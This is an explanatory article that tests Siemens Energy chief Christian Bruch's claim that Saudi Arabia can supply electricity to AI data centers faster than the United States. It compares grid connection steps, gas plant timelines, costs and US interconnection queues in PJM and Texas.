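# Can Saudi Arabia Power AI Data Centers Faster Than the United States? The Siemens Energy CEO's Claim Examined

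## What Christian Bruch said and what "faster" can mean

AI data centers are buildings full of computer chips that train and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and a developer who has the land, money and chips may still wait years for power. Governments that want the industry, including Saudi Arabia's, have started to compete on how soon they can supply power. Saudi Arabia wants to become a major host of AI computing, largely through Humain, a state-backed company developing many of the country's data centers. The United States already hosts more AI computing than any other country, but its developers face long waits for grid connections.

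On 12 October 2026, two Saudi newspapers ran an interview in which Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said he thought Saudi Arabia could supply electricity to AI data centers faster than the United States could. Siemens Energy is a German company that makes gas turbines, wind turbines, transformers and other equipment for power plants and grids. It split from the engineering group Siemens in 2020. The company does business in both markets. Power plant projects in the Middle East and gas turbines for American data centers drove the record sales and orders it reported in August 2026, according to Oman Observer's *AI data centres drive Siemens Energy growth* (2026).

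### The interview

Mohamed Fathi of Asharq Bloomberg, an Arabic business news service, interviewed Bruch at Siemens Energy's site in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, where the company is spending about $150 million on an expansion. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية قادرة على توفير الكهرباء للذكاء الاصطناعي أسرع من أمريكا* has the fullest text, in Arabic. Arab News published an English version the same day, *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah, Arab News and Asharq all belong to the Saudi Research and Media Group, a Riyadh publisher with long-standing ties to the Saudi ruling family. This makes a flattering question more likely, but it is no reason to doubt the quotations.

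The interviewer raised the comparison with America, asking whether Saudi Arabia could provide electricity to AI data centers faster than the United States. Bruch answered, in translation, "Yes, I think so." Both newspapers dropped the "I think" from their headlines.

Bruch said that Saudi Arabia had come a long way in developing its power system in recent years and was adding capacity in a coordinated way under a clear plan. Elsewhere in the interview he called the country a model of strategic planning for infrastructure. The government sets targets to 2030 and translates them into specific amounts of generating capacity, so suppliers can deliver in phases and can plan more easily than in other countries. He said a company like his needs to know whether demand will continue and whether a long-term strategy exists, and that he sees both lasting demand and such a strategy in Saudi Arabia today.

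These are a supplier's reasons. A manufacturer that can see several years of orders coming can reserve factory time for them, which probably gets power plants built sooner. It is less clear how much this helps a single developer who wants 200 megawatts at a particular site, since planners may not have foreseen that demand. Bruch gave no timeline for either country and no pair of projects to compare. His claim is a judgment from someone who deals with both power systems, and it has to be tested against other people's data.

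Bruch said Saudi Arabia could supply data centers at a "very competitive" cost, and that the United States would not always remain the only destination for them. The two countries differ less on cost than this might suggest. In *Speed to Power*, an episode of Columbia University's podcast Columbia Energy Exchange, he said he did not expect Europe ever to match either the Middle East or the United States on energy cost.

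Fathi also asked about talks with Humain, but Bruch disclosed no specific agreements. He predicted many announcements of bigger data centers in the kingdom and said his company would supply equipment while others ran the sites. Siemens Energy markets itself on speed, offering on its page for data center customers to cut their time to market "by up to two years". Seven weeks after the interview, the company disclosed a €1.4 billion contract for Saudi grid equipment, according to trend's *Siemens Energy erzielt Milliarden-Deal in Saudi-Arabien* (2026).

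### Units, and the steps to an energized site

Engineers measure power stations and data centers in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), which are units of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. Siemens Energy (2025) equated the 3.6 GW of two new Saudi gas plants with the needs of around 1.5 million homes. At that ratio, a 100 MW data center uses as much power as about 42,000 homes.

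A data center's size in megawatts can mean its IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers alone, or the total power the site needs, which includes cooling and other overheads. If those overheads add 30%, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity needs 130 MW of supply. Companies often announce a number without saying which they mean.

Time to power is the time from a developer's request for electricity to the day the site can draw it. Rules differ between countries, but the work has to be done in much the same order everywhere for engineering reasons.

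1. The developer asks the utility or grid operator for a supply at a named site, stating how many megawatts it wants, by when, and how quickly its demand will rise.
2. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new customer on it. An AI campus is a large load, meaning a single customer big enough to need its own study, since it can overload lines or disturb the voltage far from the site.
3. The two sides sign an agreement. It settles who pays for new equipment, how much power the utility guarantees, and whether the utility may cut the supply in an emergency.
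4. The utility or its contractors obtain land and permits, order the transformers and switchgear, and build the lines and the substation, which brings the voltage down to a level the site can use.
5. If the region has no spare generation, someone has to build a power plant, with its own fuel supply and its own grid connection.
6. Engineers test the equipment and energize the site. The developer then raises its demand in stages as the chips arrive.

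Some of this work can overlap, but a single late transformer can delay all the work that follows. A data center with on-site power generation can start running before the grid work is complete, or without it.

Saudi developers go through these steps too. Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (2026) lists grid connections and high-voltage substations among the kingdom's main challenges. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Humain signed two loans with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund on 8 November 2026. One, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections sized for as much as 1 GW of future IT capacity. The other, of up to $293 million, is for chips that would use about 25 MW. If each loan covered the full cost, the grid works would cost about $0.4 million per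 megawatt and the chips nearly $12 million. The loans may well not cover the full cost, but the gap is wide enough to show that unfinished grid works could leave far more expensive chips idle.

### Four meanings of "faster"

People who compare countries on speed may have any of four measures in mind.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a grid connection | The developer requests a supply | The utility energizes the site |
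| Time to build new generation | A buyer orders the plant | The plant delivers power |
| Time from groundbreaking to a running data center | Construction begins | The computers run |
| Gigawatts added per year | No clock: this is a rate for the whole country | |

The United States looks worst on grid connection times, which the Dutch bank Rabobank puts at 36 to 84 months. Such figures need care because both power plants and electricity customers wait for connections. When Bruch spoke on the podcast of thousands of gigawatts waiting for a connection, he seems to have meant power plants. A country could clear that backlog while data centers still waited for substations.

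New generation is slow to build almost everywhere, and the choice of technology can matter more than the choice of country. Rabobank's lead times range from 90 days for fuel cells to between three and seven years for heavy-duty gas turbines. Lead time also depends on which stage counts as completion. Siemens Energy announced its order for the Saudi plants Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 in March 2025. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the plants were then scheduled to begin supplying the grid in 2027 in simple cycle, with the gas turbines running alone, and to move in 2028 to combined cycle, in which a steam turbine uses their waste heat. The planned lead time was therefore about two years to simple cycle or three to combined cycle.

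Rabobank estimates that building the data center itself takes 12 to 24 months. Measuring speed from groundbreaking leaves out earlier delays, so a project that waited four years for a grid agreement and then took one year to build looks quick. This measure also favors developers who avoid the grid. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in four months by generating its own power with truck-mounted gas turbines and engines. By this measure, some US projects have been very fast even though the country's grid connections remained slow.

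The gigawatts a country adds per year depend heavily on its size. Al-Kinani gives the Saudi goals as 3 GW of data center capacity by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, an increase of just under 1 GW a year between those dates. In the United States, Rabobank counts more than 130 GW of energy projects that developers have proposed for data centers outside the ordinary grid supply. Many of those may never be built, but even a tenth of that capacity would be nearly twice the Saudi goal for 2034.

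A country can add far more capacity than another and still keep each customer waiting longer, because the wait depends on demand as well as supply. For a queue that moves in order, a rough rule is:

wait in years = gigawatts already in the queue ÷ gigawatts connected per year

Suppose a large country connects 10 GW a year and has 50 GW of requests ahead of a new developer, who therefore waits five years. A small country connects 1 GW a year and has 2 GW ahead, so the same developer would wait two years there. The small country is much faster for that developer, though it adds a tenth as much capacity each year. But if three more 1 GW campuses apply first, the wait in the small country rises from two years to five, while the same campuses would add less than four months in the large one. Real queues are messier because many requests are speculative and drop out, but a short wait for the first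 few campuses in Saudi Arabia still would not guarantee a short wait for the tenth.

Bruch did not specify which measure he meant. The reasons he gave were coordinated capacity additions and targets to 2030, which best fit new generation as the measure. On the podcast, he also explained "speed to power" as the speed of deploying generation. But his other remark about time in the October interview was about when a data center starts running.

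### What six months are worth

That remark was that bringing a data center's start forward by six months, or putting it back by six, can make a big difference while AI is advancing so quickly. A Saudi project gives a sense of the money. On 31 August 2026 Humain and Together AI, an American company that rents out AI computing, announced a 250 MW data center in the kingdom, and in their press release they forecast "over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year". Taking $5 billion as the figure:

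$5 billion ÷ 250 MW = $20 million per megawatt per year

$20 million × 100 MW × half a year = $1 billion

So six months of a 100 MW site would be worth about $1 billion in revenue. The forecast assumes that all the chips are installed and in constant use. Techstrong.it reported that Together AI does not expect its full allocation of 120,000 chips until 2027, and to bring in $5 billion a year, each chip would have to earn about $4.75 for every hour of the year. The companies did not say whether the 250 MW is IT capacity or the supply to the whole site.

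Contracts elsewhere suggest that $20 million is toward the high end but plausible. Modo Energy, which analyzes electricity markets, calculates $9.7 million per megawatt per year for Microsoft's agreement with the data center operator IREN, and cites $20 million to $25 million for four deals by the cloud company Nebius. SemiAnalysis estimates $10 million to $12 million. At these rates, 100 MW would bring in roughly $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion in half a year.

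The owner has to use that revenue to pay for the chips, the building, the staff, the electricity and the interest on its loans. If the customer's contract runs for the same number of years from a later date, most of the missing revenue is delayed rather than lost. The lasting loss comes from interest on idle equipment and from chips that age before they earn anything. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. Half of that, roughly $250 million for six months, is probably a better guide than $1 billion to what an owner would pay for speed. The paper still concludes, much as Bruch does, that how soon a data center gets power matters more than the price of energy.

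*Project Stalled*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, gives a steeper estimate of the loss from delay. For a 60 MW site, the internal rate of return (roughly the yearly return on the money invested) falls from 17.1% on schedule to 12.6% after a three-month delay and 8.8% after six months. These figures deserve less weight because they come second-hand from an opinion article, and because a return that nearly halves in six months is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's estimate of a loss of about 5% of value in a year, unless the project carries heavy debt or loses its customer.

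Getting power sooner is worth even more to a company that sells the output of its own AI models instead of renting out chips. In another article, SemiAnalysis calculated that Anthropic and its competitors could earn back the value of a power plant from 20 days of such revenue. Such a company can afford to pay well over the grid price for electricity that arrives sooner.

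## The case for Saudi Arabia: a planned power system

Bruch's argument works best as a claim about when the work starts, since planning does not make a turbine factory run much faster. A government that decides years ahead which plants and lines it wants can order them before any data center developer asks for power. The developer then waits only for the line and substation serving its own site. If Saudi Arabia works this way, Bruch is probably right, at least for sites its planners had in mind.

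### Who decides what

The energy ministry sets national targets for generating capacity and fuel, and it oversees the renewables program. The state-owned Saudi Power Procurement Company (SPPC) is the single buyer of electricity, according to the legal guide Chambers and Partners' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), so a company that wants to build a large plant for the grid has to sign a power purchase agreement with it. These contracts usually run for 25 years or more.

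Saudi Energy, formerly the Saudi Electricity Company, is the dominant utility. Its own 38 power plants had a capacity of 56.9 GW in mid-2026, according to its *H1 2026 Earnings Release* (2026). It also operates the national grid, which carries around 97% of the country's electricity, according to the energy newsletter MEES. A subsidiary, the National Electricity Transmission Company, handles the high-voltage network and signs connection agreements with very large customers.

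The state controls all of these bodies, the gas supplier, Saudi Aramco, and the most important customer, Humain. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of Humain and Aramco recently acquired the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). If Humain, the utility and the gas company disagree about who should pay for a substation, the government can settle it. A private or foreign developer might not get the same treatment.

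Saudi Energy also has a financial reason to build early, because its permitted revenue rises with the value of the grid it owns. In the first half of 2026 it spent 38.7 billion riyals ($10.3 billion) on capital projects, 6% more than a year before. Many American utilities have a similar incentive, but they usually have to persuade a state commission that customers need the investment.

### From a national target to a grid connection

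The Nairyah 2 gas plant is a good example of the process because *Nawras Power*, an entry in the MEED Projects database of construction projects, gives dates for nearly every stage.

1. **Target.** The ministry decides how much capacity the country needs and of what kind. SPPC turns this into named plants with a size and a location.
2. **Tender.** In February 2024 SPPC had a list of approved developers and asked them for bids by 30 June. It extended the deadline twice, to mid-August, and received two bids.
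3. **Award.** In November 2024 SPPC chose a consortium of Taqa of Abu Dhabi, Jera of Japan and the Saudi company Albawani. The consortium already had Siemens Energy as its turbine supplier.
4. **Finance.** The consortium closed its loans in September 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025), which advised it, counts seven financiers and a combined investment of $4 billion in Nairyah 2 and its sister plant, Rumah 2.
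5. **Construction and grid link.** The developers build the plant and its connection to the grid substation. The transmission company is responsible for the network beyond that point.
6. **Operation.** The plant starts in simple cycle and later moves to combined cycle. MEED Projects gives April 2028 as the completion date.

The whole process takes 50 months from the request for bids, 19 of which passed before the loans closed. A planned system still involves a good deal of paperwork, but planners can complete it before the customer arrives.

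Some American steps have no real counterpart in Saudi Arabia. In much of the United States, private companies choose where to propose power plants, and each proposal joins a queue for the grid operator to study what upgrades it needs and who should pay for them. When one project drops out, the operator may have to redo the study for the others. SPPC picks the plants before it asks for bids, so the Saudi grid operator does not have to study hundreds of speculative proposals that compete for the same lines.

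An American utility that wants to build its own power plant generally needs approval from its state's utility commission, after hearings at which customers and competitors can object. A power line that crosses several states may need a permit from each of them. Saudi Arabia has one main grid company and no state utility commissions. A Saudi developer therefore avoids some of these approvals and hearings, but still has to do all the physical work of building plants and power lines.

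The American hearings give customers a chance to object before they pay for a plant or line that nobody ends up using. A Saudi planner who overestimates demand faces less opposition, and the state or its electricity customers bear the cost.

Because a data center buys electricity rather than selling it, it follows a different process from a power plant and applies to Saudi Energy or the transmission company. Saudi Energy cut the time it takes to connect new customers by 14% in 2025, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Energy Reports Highest-Ever Operating Revenues of SAR102.2 Billion*. But the company has 11.6 million customers and added about 47,000 in one quarter of 2026, nearly all of them presumably homes and small businesses. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how long a 200 MW campus would wait.

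### Are the gas plants on schedule?

Two pairs of plants with Siemens Energy turbines give a partial test of Saudi planning. The developers of the older pair, Taiba 2 and Qassim 2, signed a power purchase agreement in November 2023, and Siemens Energy confirmed its $1.5 billion order in June 2024, according to the trade magazine MEED's *Siemens Energy confirms $1.5bn Saudi power deal* (2024). Siemens Energy put the output at about 2,000 MW per site, and MEED put it at 1,800 MW. The higher figure seems right, because MEED's *Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 reach $3.9bn financial close* gives a combined capacity of 3,960 MW. The plan was to run the plants in simple cycle in 2026 and in combined cycle a year later.

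The first gas turbine reached Qassim 2 in April 2025, ten months after Siemens Energy confirmed the order, according to MEED's *First Siemens Energy turbine reaches Qassim 2* (2025). It is unclear whether either plant has met its 2026 date.

The news is better for a separate pair of plants, Taiba 1 and Qassim 1. In March 2026 MEES reported that the contractor had ignited the first gas turbines at both plants, and that commercial operation was due in 2027. Saudi Energy then announced that "Taiba and Qassim" had passed their reliability tests in the second quarter and were expected to begin initial operation in the third. It didn't number the plants, but it must have meant the first pair, since ACWA Power's *TAIBA 1 IPP* lists the utility as a 40% shareholder in Taiba 1. This is only indirect evidence about Taiba 2 and Qassim 2. The state awarded all four contracts in 2023, but the second pair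 has a different contractor.

The newer Siemens Energy pair, Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2, has not reached its first deadline yet. According to Clifford Chance, each plant is to deliver at least 1,000 MW in simple cycle at first and 1,800 MW when complete, give or take 5%. So the 2027 date covers a little over half of the pair's 3.6 GW. EnterpriseAM's *Taqa + partners reach financial close on Saudi power plants* reported that the developers were still keeping to their 2027 and 2028 dates when the loans closed. In January 2026, four months into construction, MEED Projects recorded 26% progress at Nairyah 2. There was no sign of a delay then, but most of the work remained.

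| Plants | Contract or award | First power | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiba 1 and Qassim 1 | 2023 | Expected in third quarter of 2026 | 2027 |
| Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 | November 2023 | Planned for 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 | November 2024 | Planned for 2027 | Planned for 2028 |
| Rabigh 2 expansion | April 2026 | Planned for May 2029 | Not announced separately |

The last row is the most recent large gas project. Saudi Energy signed a 31-year power agreement for the 2.3 GW plant in April 2026. An Egyptian and Chinese consortium won the construction contract in October, and operations are due to start in May 2029, according to Arab News' *Egypt’s Elsewedy Electric, China’s Sinohydro sign $2.2bn Saudi power plant contract* (2026). The planned start is 37 months after the power agreement and 31 months after the construction contract.

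Saudi Arabia seems to need two to three years from contract to first power, and another year for full output. This is toward the fast end of Rabobank's range of three to seven years for heavy-duty gas turbines. Even in Saudi Arabia, a data center that needed a gas plant not yet planned would wait about four years, including the tender. The kingdom's advantage is that it already has several plants on the way.

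Saudi Arabia's record on renewables is weaker, and it may miss the 2030 targets that Bruch praised. The government wants 130 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, but Power Technology expects only about 74 GW. Saudi Energy had connected 17.8 GW by the middle of 2026 and would have to connect about 25 GW a year to reach 130 GW by the end of 2030. Saudi Gulf Projects' *Saudi Arabia Sets New Benchmark with 24.4 GW of Power Purchase Agreements* (2026) reports that the country signed agreements for 24.4 GW in all of 2025 and calls this one of the largest annual expansions anywhere. The article describes the agreements as solar and wind, but they appear to include a 3 GW gas plant.

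Suppliers can still plan around a target the country will miss, as long as orders keep coming. A data center developer should pay more attention to signed contracts than to the target. Saudi Energy has prepared its grid for 81.7 GW of renewables, which is much closer to the forecast than to the target.

### Building the grid ahead of demand

On 13 October 2026, the day after Bruch's interview appeared, *Saudi Arabia upgrading 50% of power grid as demand climbs from industry* (Joudah, 2026) gave two different accounts of a large grid upgrade. According to the headline, Saudi Arabia is upgrading half of its grid, but according to the summary, about half of the upgrade is for data centers and AI. The summary's account would be surprising, because data center demand is small beside the rest of the country's growth. Neither account is precise enough to show how soon a particular campus could get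 power.

Saudi Energy's own counts are more useful. In the first half of 2026 it energized 49 new transmission substations, nearly two a week. Its transmission substation capacity grew 9% in a year, and the length of its lines grew 4%. Peak demand rose 3% in 2025, and the amount of electricity the company sold in the first half of 2026 was flat. Some of the new equipment serves remote solar and wind farms and won't help a data center near Riyadh, but the grid is growing faster than demand, which is roughly what building ahead should look like.

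The company has also bought equipment years in advance. The €1.4 billion contract that Siemens Energy disclosed in November covers transformers and other grid components over seven years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Siemens Energy Wins $1.5 Billion Deal to Supply Saudi Power Grid Equipment* (2026). Bruch was praising this kind of visibility, and his company is one of the main beneficiaries.

In December 2026 Saudi Energy signed a contract for a new 3,000 MW link between the Eastern and Central regions, according to MEED's *Saudi Energy signs 3,000MW high-voltage link deal* (2026). The link will use direct current, with converter stations at each end to change the grid's alternating current into direct current and back. Direct current reduces losses over long distances and lets operators set exactly how much power flows. The Eastern region is the center of the oil and gas industry, while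 the Central region, which includes Riyadh, used 32% of the electricity sold on the grid in 2025. The link could help supply data centers around the capital, but it will not carry power for some years.

#### The Al-Saad agreement and the Humain loans

The clearest example of a grid connection for AI is at Al-Saad, east of Riyadh, where Humain is developing a data center site. On 1 September 2026 the transmission company signed an agreement with Humain to bring electricity there, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية للطاقة توقّع 3 اتفاقيات لدعم مراكز البيانات* (2026). Saudi Energy's project development subsidiary signed two other agreements the same day, with the data center company center3 and with Huawei, but these were only frameworks for future cooperation. The announcement did not give a size in megawatts or a date, so it does not show how long the connection will take.

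The two loans that Humain signed in November are stronger evidence. One is for up to 1.4 billion riyals for grid works, and the other is for up to 1.1 billion for chips. They were the first loans under a state program for financing AI data centers, according to Arab News, and they followed a January framework that covered 250 MW. The grid works are sized for up to 1 GW, four times the capacity in the framework and about 40 times what the first chips need.

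This looks wasteful, but idle grid works cost fairly little. Suppose that Humain borrows the full 1.4 billion riyals, or $373 million, at an interest rate of 6%:

$373 million × 6% = about $22 million a year

Carnegie's estimate implies that a six-month delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data center roughly $250 million. Humain could pay interest on unused grid works for about 11 years before the interest added up to the cost of one such delay. If a large customer is at all likely to come, it makes sense to build the substation first. Building early is also easier for a state-backed company with a state lender than for a private developer that has to show its bank a signed tenant.

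But a large substation can deliver enough electricity only if the country has enough power plants and fuel.

### Capacity, peak demand and fuel

Saudi electricity demand reaches its peak in summer, when air conditioners run hardest. The record for 2025 was 77.08 GW, according to MEES. National capacity is harder to pin down, because Saudi Energy's 56.9 GW covers only its own fleet. Al Riyadh Daily puts the company's share of national generation at 57%. If its share of capacity is about the same, a rough estimate for the summer of 2025, when its fleet was slightly smaller, is:

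56.3 GW ÷ 0.57 = about 99 GW of national capacity

99 GW − 13 GW of solar and wind = 86 GW that can run at any hour

86 GW − 77 GW of peak demand = 9 GW to spare

That is a margin of about 12%. Grid planners often want about 15% because some plants always break down, so Saudi Arabia had limited room to spare. The true margin may be several gigawatts higher or lower, since the 57% may refer to electricity produced rather than capacity. Solar power also helps on hot afternoons, but not after sunset.

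Data centers could need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to Al-Kinani. The low figure is roughly the 3 GW target for 2030 minus the 467 MW of data centers reported in the article for early 2023. The high figure presumably includes more capacity for cooling and reserves.

That is manageable for a country of this size. If peak demand keeps growing by 3% a year, it will rise by about 12 GW between 2025 and 2030 even without AI. Data centers would add between a fifth and two fifths to that growth. The six gas plants in the first three rows of the table have a combined capacity of more than 11 GW, and Saudi Energy counts 23.4 GW of gas projects under development.

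Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 will replace old oil-fired stations, according to Siemens Energy (2025), so they will add less than their full 3.6 GW to total capacity. The utility is also getting more from its existing plants. By the end of 2025 it had renovated 45 old generating units, which added 2.1 GW, according to Al Riyadh Daily. That is almost as much as the low estimate for data centers.

Saudi Arabia also has plenty of unused capacity for most of the year, so a new data center strains the system only during the hottest weeks. The grid sold 349 TWh in 2025, an average of about 40 GW, or just over half the summer peak. Batteries can cover some of the hours when the system is strained. Saudi Energy expanded its battery storage from 8 to 18 GWh in the second quarter of 2026, enough to supply 4.5 GW for four hours. Chambers and Partners adds that the Gulf states are strengthening the power lines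 between them, but their trade in electricity remains small, and the neighbors also have hot summers.

#### Gas is the weaker point

Data centers run day and night, so they add proportionally more to fuel use than to peak demand. A constant load of 5 GW would be about 6% of the 2025 peak, but over a year it would use 44 TWh, or nearly 13% of all the electricity the grid sold. Renewables cannot yet supply much of that. MEES reported that solar and wind plants produced 24.7 TWh in 2025, just over 5% of the country's generation. Data centers drawing a constant 2.5 GW would use most of that output.

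Much of the rest has to come from gas, and data centers will have to compete for it. Saudi Energy is converting 22.3 GW of its plants from liquid fuels to gas, which will increase demand for gas. Aramco is expanding its pipeline network, the Master Gas System. In August 2026 a Chinese contractor won work on the network's third phase, according to MEED's *Chinese contractor wins Saudi power and gas contracts* (2026).

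Part of the kingdom's gas is produced along with oil, so when Aramco produces less oil, it also produces less gas. This happened in 2026, after the war with Iran blocked oil exports. Egypt Oil & Gas' *Saudi Arabia Faces Summer Power Crunch*, citing Reuters, reported that analysts expected Saudi power plants to burn more imported fuel oil that summer. The ability to switch fuels is valuable, and Saudi Energy reported meeting record demand during the Hajj pilgrimage without an interruption. But the planners relied on a gas supply that turned out to depend on oil tankers getting through the Strait of Hormuz.

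### How much cheaper is Saudi electricity?

Bruch also said that Saudi Arabia could supply data centers at a very competitive cost. That depends on which tariff the data center pays. Under the tariffs in force from 2018, industrial customers paid 0.18 riyals (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and large commercial customers paid 0.30 riyals (8 cents) for most of their electricity. American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents in 2024. Prices in both countries may have changed since, and a very large campus can often negotiate its own terms.

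On these older figures, a data center on the Saudi industrial tariff would pay 40% less than the American average, and one on the commercial tariff would save nothing. For a site that draws 100 MW all year, the industrial tariff works out as follows:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours

At 4.8 cents: about $42 million a year

At 8 cents: about $70 million a year

The saving is $28 million a year, so it would take about nine years to make up for the $250 million that a six-month delay might cost. Whether Bruch is right about speed therefore matters much more than the difference in price. American prices also vary a great deal by state, so a developer who can choose the location may find a smaller gap.

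Subsidy explains at least part of the low industrial tariff. In the first half of 2026, Saudi Energy produced 109 TWh of electricity but recorded fuel costs of only 47 million riyals (about $13 million) in its accounts. Even at $2 per million British thermal units, a very low price for gas, the fuel would have cost roughly $1.7 billion. Another state body probably pays for it. Saudi Energy has signed "energy conversion agreements" with SPPC for several of its plants, and under such contracts the buyer normally provides the fuel and pays the plant to turn it into electricity.

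The company's revenue supports the same conclusion. It took in 52.2 billion riyals on sales of 160.7 TWh, or about 32 halalas per kilowatt-hour, and its own costs included hardly any fuel. Some of that revenue comes from other businesses, and a factory or data center connected directly to the high-voltage grid costs less to serve than a household. Still, a customer on the old industrial tariff would pay little more than half the average, and other customers or the state would have to cover any shortfall.

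Saudi gas is cheap to produce, so subsidies explain only part of its low price. But gas used to power a data center cannot replace oil in another power plant, and Saudi Arabia could have exported that oil. The government gives up this export revenue for as long as it thinks AI is worth it. A developer planning to stay for 15 years would therefore want the electricity price written into its contract.

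## The case for the United States: ways around a slow grid

Few people on the American side dispute that the grid is slow. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, and its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes "a host of urgent challenges" in supplying large loads and cites companies that complained of significant delays. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that not all of them will be built.

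The argument against Bruch's claim is that a US developer with enough money can avoid waiting for a full grid connection by generating its own power, buying a site that is already connected, or accepting a supply that the grid operator may interrupt.

### Why a large load waits

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. A data center developer there usually applies to the local utility that owns the lines, not to PJM. Each utility has its own study process and requirements, so a developer unsure of getting power in one place has good reason to apply in several.

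The utility then studies whether its grid can supply the new site even with a line out of service. FERC noted that these studies often take about nine months in regions with a separate process for large loads, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. FERC wants them to take 60 to 90 days, which would save about six months, or only 7% to 17% of the 36 to 84 months Rabobank gives for the whole connection.

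Most of the remaining time probably goes on building lines and substations, and the transformers and circuit breakers for them are scarce worldwide. In PJM the utility plans local lines itself, and PJM checks only that they do no harm to the wider grid. Larger needs go into PJM's regional plan. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Northern Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM:

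$12 billion ÷ 10 GW = $1.2 million per megawatt

For a 100 MW site, that is $120 million, or about half of what a six-month delay might cost its owner on Carnegie's estimate. Many developers would gladly pay that to get power sooner, but it is harder to settle who pays if they never build.

Under PJM's rules, customers in the local utility's zone pay for local lines. For the largest regional lines, PJM spreads half the cost over all its zones according to their demand and charges the other half to the zones that use the line most. A household can therefore end up paying for a line meant for a data center that was never built. Consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC's June order still failed to address this risk, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026), and such disputes also take time.

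A finished transmission line helps little without enough power plants to supply it. PJM buys generating capacity in advance, and its auction for 2027–28 ended 6.6 GW short of what it needs for reliability, according to FERC (2026). PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to stay off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, but FERC denied its complaint in March 2026, as RTO Insider reported. The decision helps developers because a shortage of power plants does not automatically keep a data center off the grid, but other customers share the risk of blackouts and higher prices.

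### Two queues

Power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid, though people often quote its length as if it applied to data centers. PJM studies proposed plants in groups, in three phases, along with requests for long-term transmission service. A utility that adds a data center to its existing demand normally just notifies PJM and changes its service agreement. A slow queue for plants still affects data centers because it leaves less spare power for them.

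FERC sped up the queue for power plants somewhat in 2026. It approved an expedited track for up to ten large projects a year, which took full effect on 31 July, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Those plants still have to be built, so the track will not help a data center that wants power in 2027.

#### PJM and Northern Virginia

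PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. It has since cut the 2030 figure by less than 1 GW. Saudi Arabia's goal for 2030 is a tenth as large. One utility, AES Ohio, forecasts 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

The longest waits are in Northern Virginia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Dominion Energy, the main utility there, was telling developers that sites above 100 MW could take up to seven years to connect. This matches the top of Rabobank's range.

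Some of the expected demand is already fading. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants by September. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction, as Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). By November, lower utility forecasts of large loads had shrunk the planned purchase from 6,800 MW to perhaps as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The purchase fell by a larger percentage than demand did because it was meant to cover only the gap between supply and demand, and cutting the forecast by 6 GW closed most of that gap. Still, the cut suggests that a good deal of the demand in the queue is speculative.

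#### Texas

Texas has even more requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking more than 438 GW of proposed large loads in June 2026, though nobody expects developers to build all of them. By early August the figure was about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it from data centers and more than five times the grid's record peak demand, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

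ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. It received 225 new requests in 2025, and each study risked being out of date as soon as another developer nearby applied or dropped out. ERCOT has therefore designed a group study, called Batch Zero, that covers many projects at once and produces a single transmission plan. A developer could get part of the power it requested early. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives the example of a site that asks for 500 MW by 2028 and receives 100 MW at first, while the utility upgrades the lines.

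About 205 GW qualified for the first batch, according to ERCOT (2026), while 315 projects did not because they lacked a suitable study. The Houston utility CenterPoint thinks 14 GW of its requests will probably qualify, as Walton reported in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (2026). That is twice the Saudi goal for 2034.

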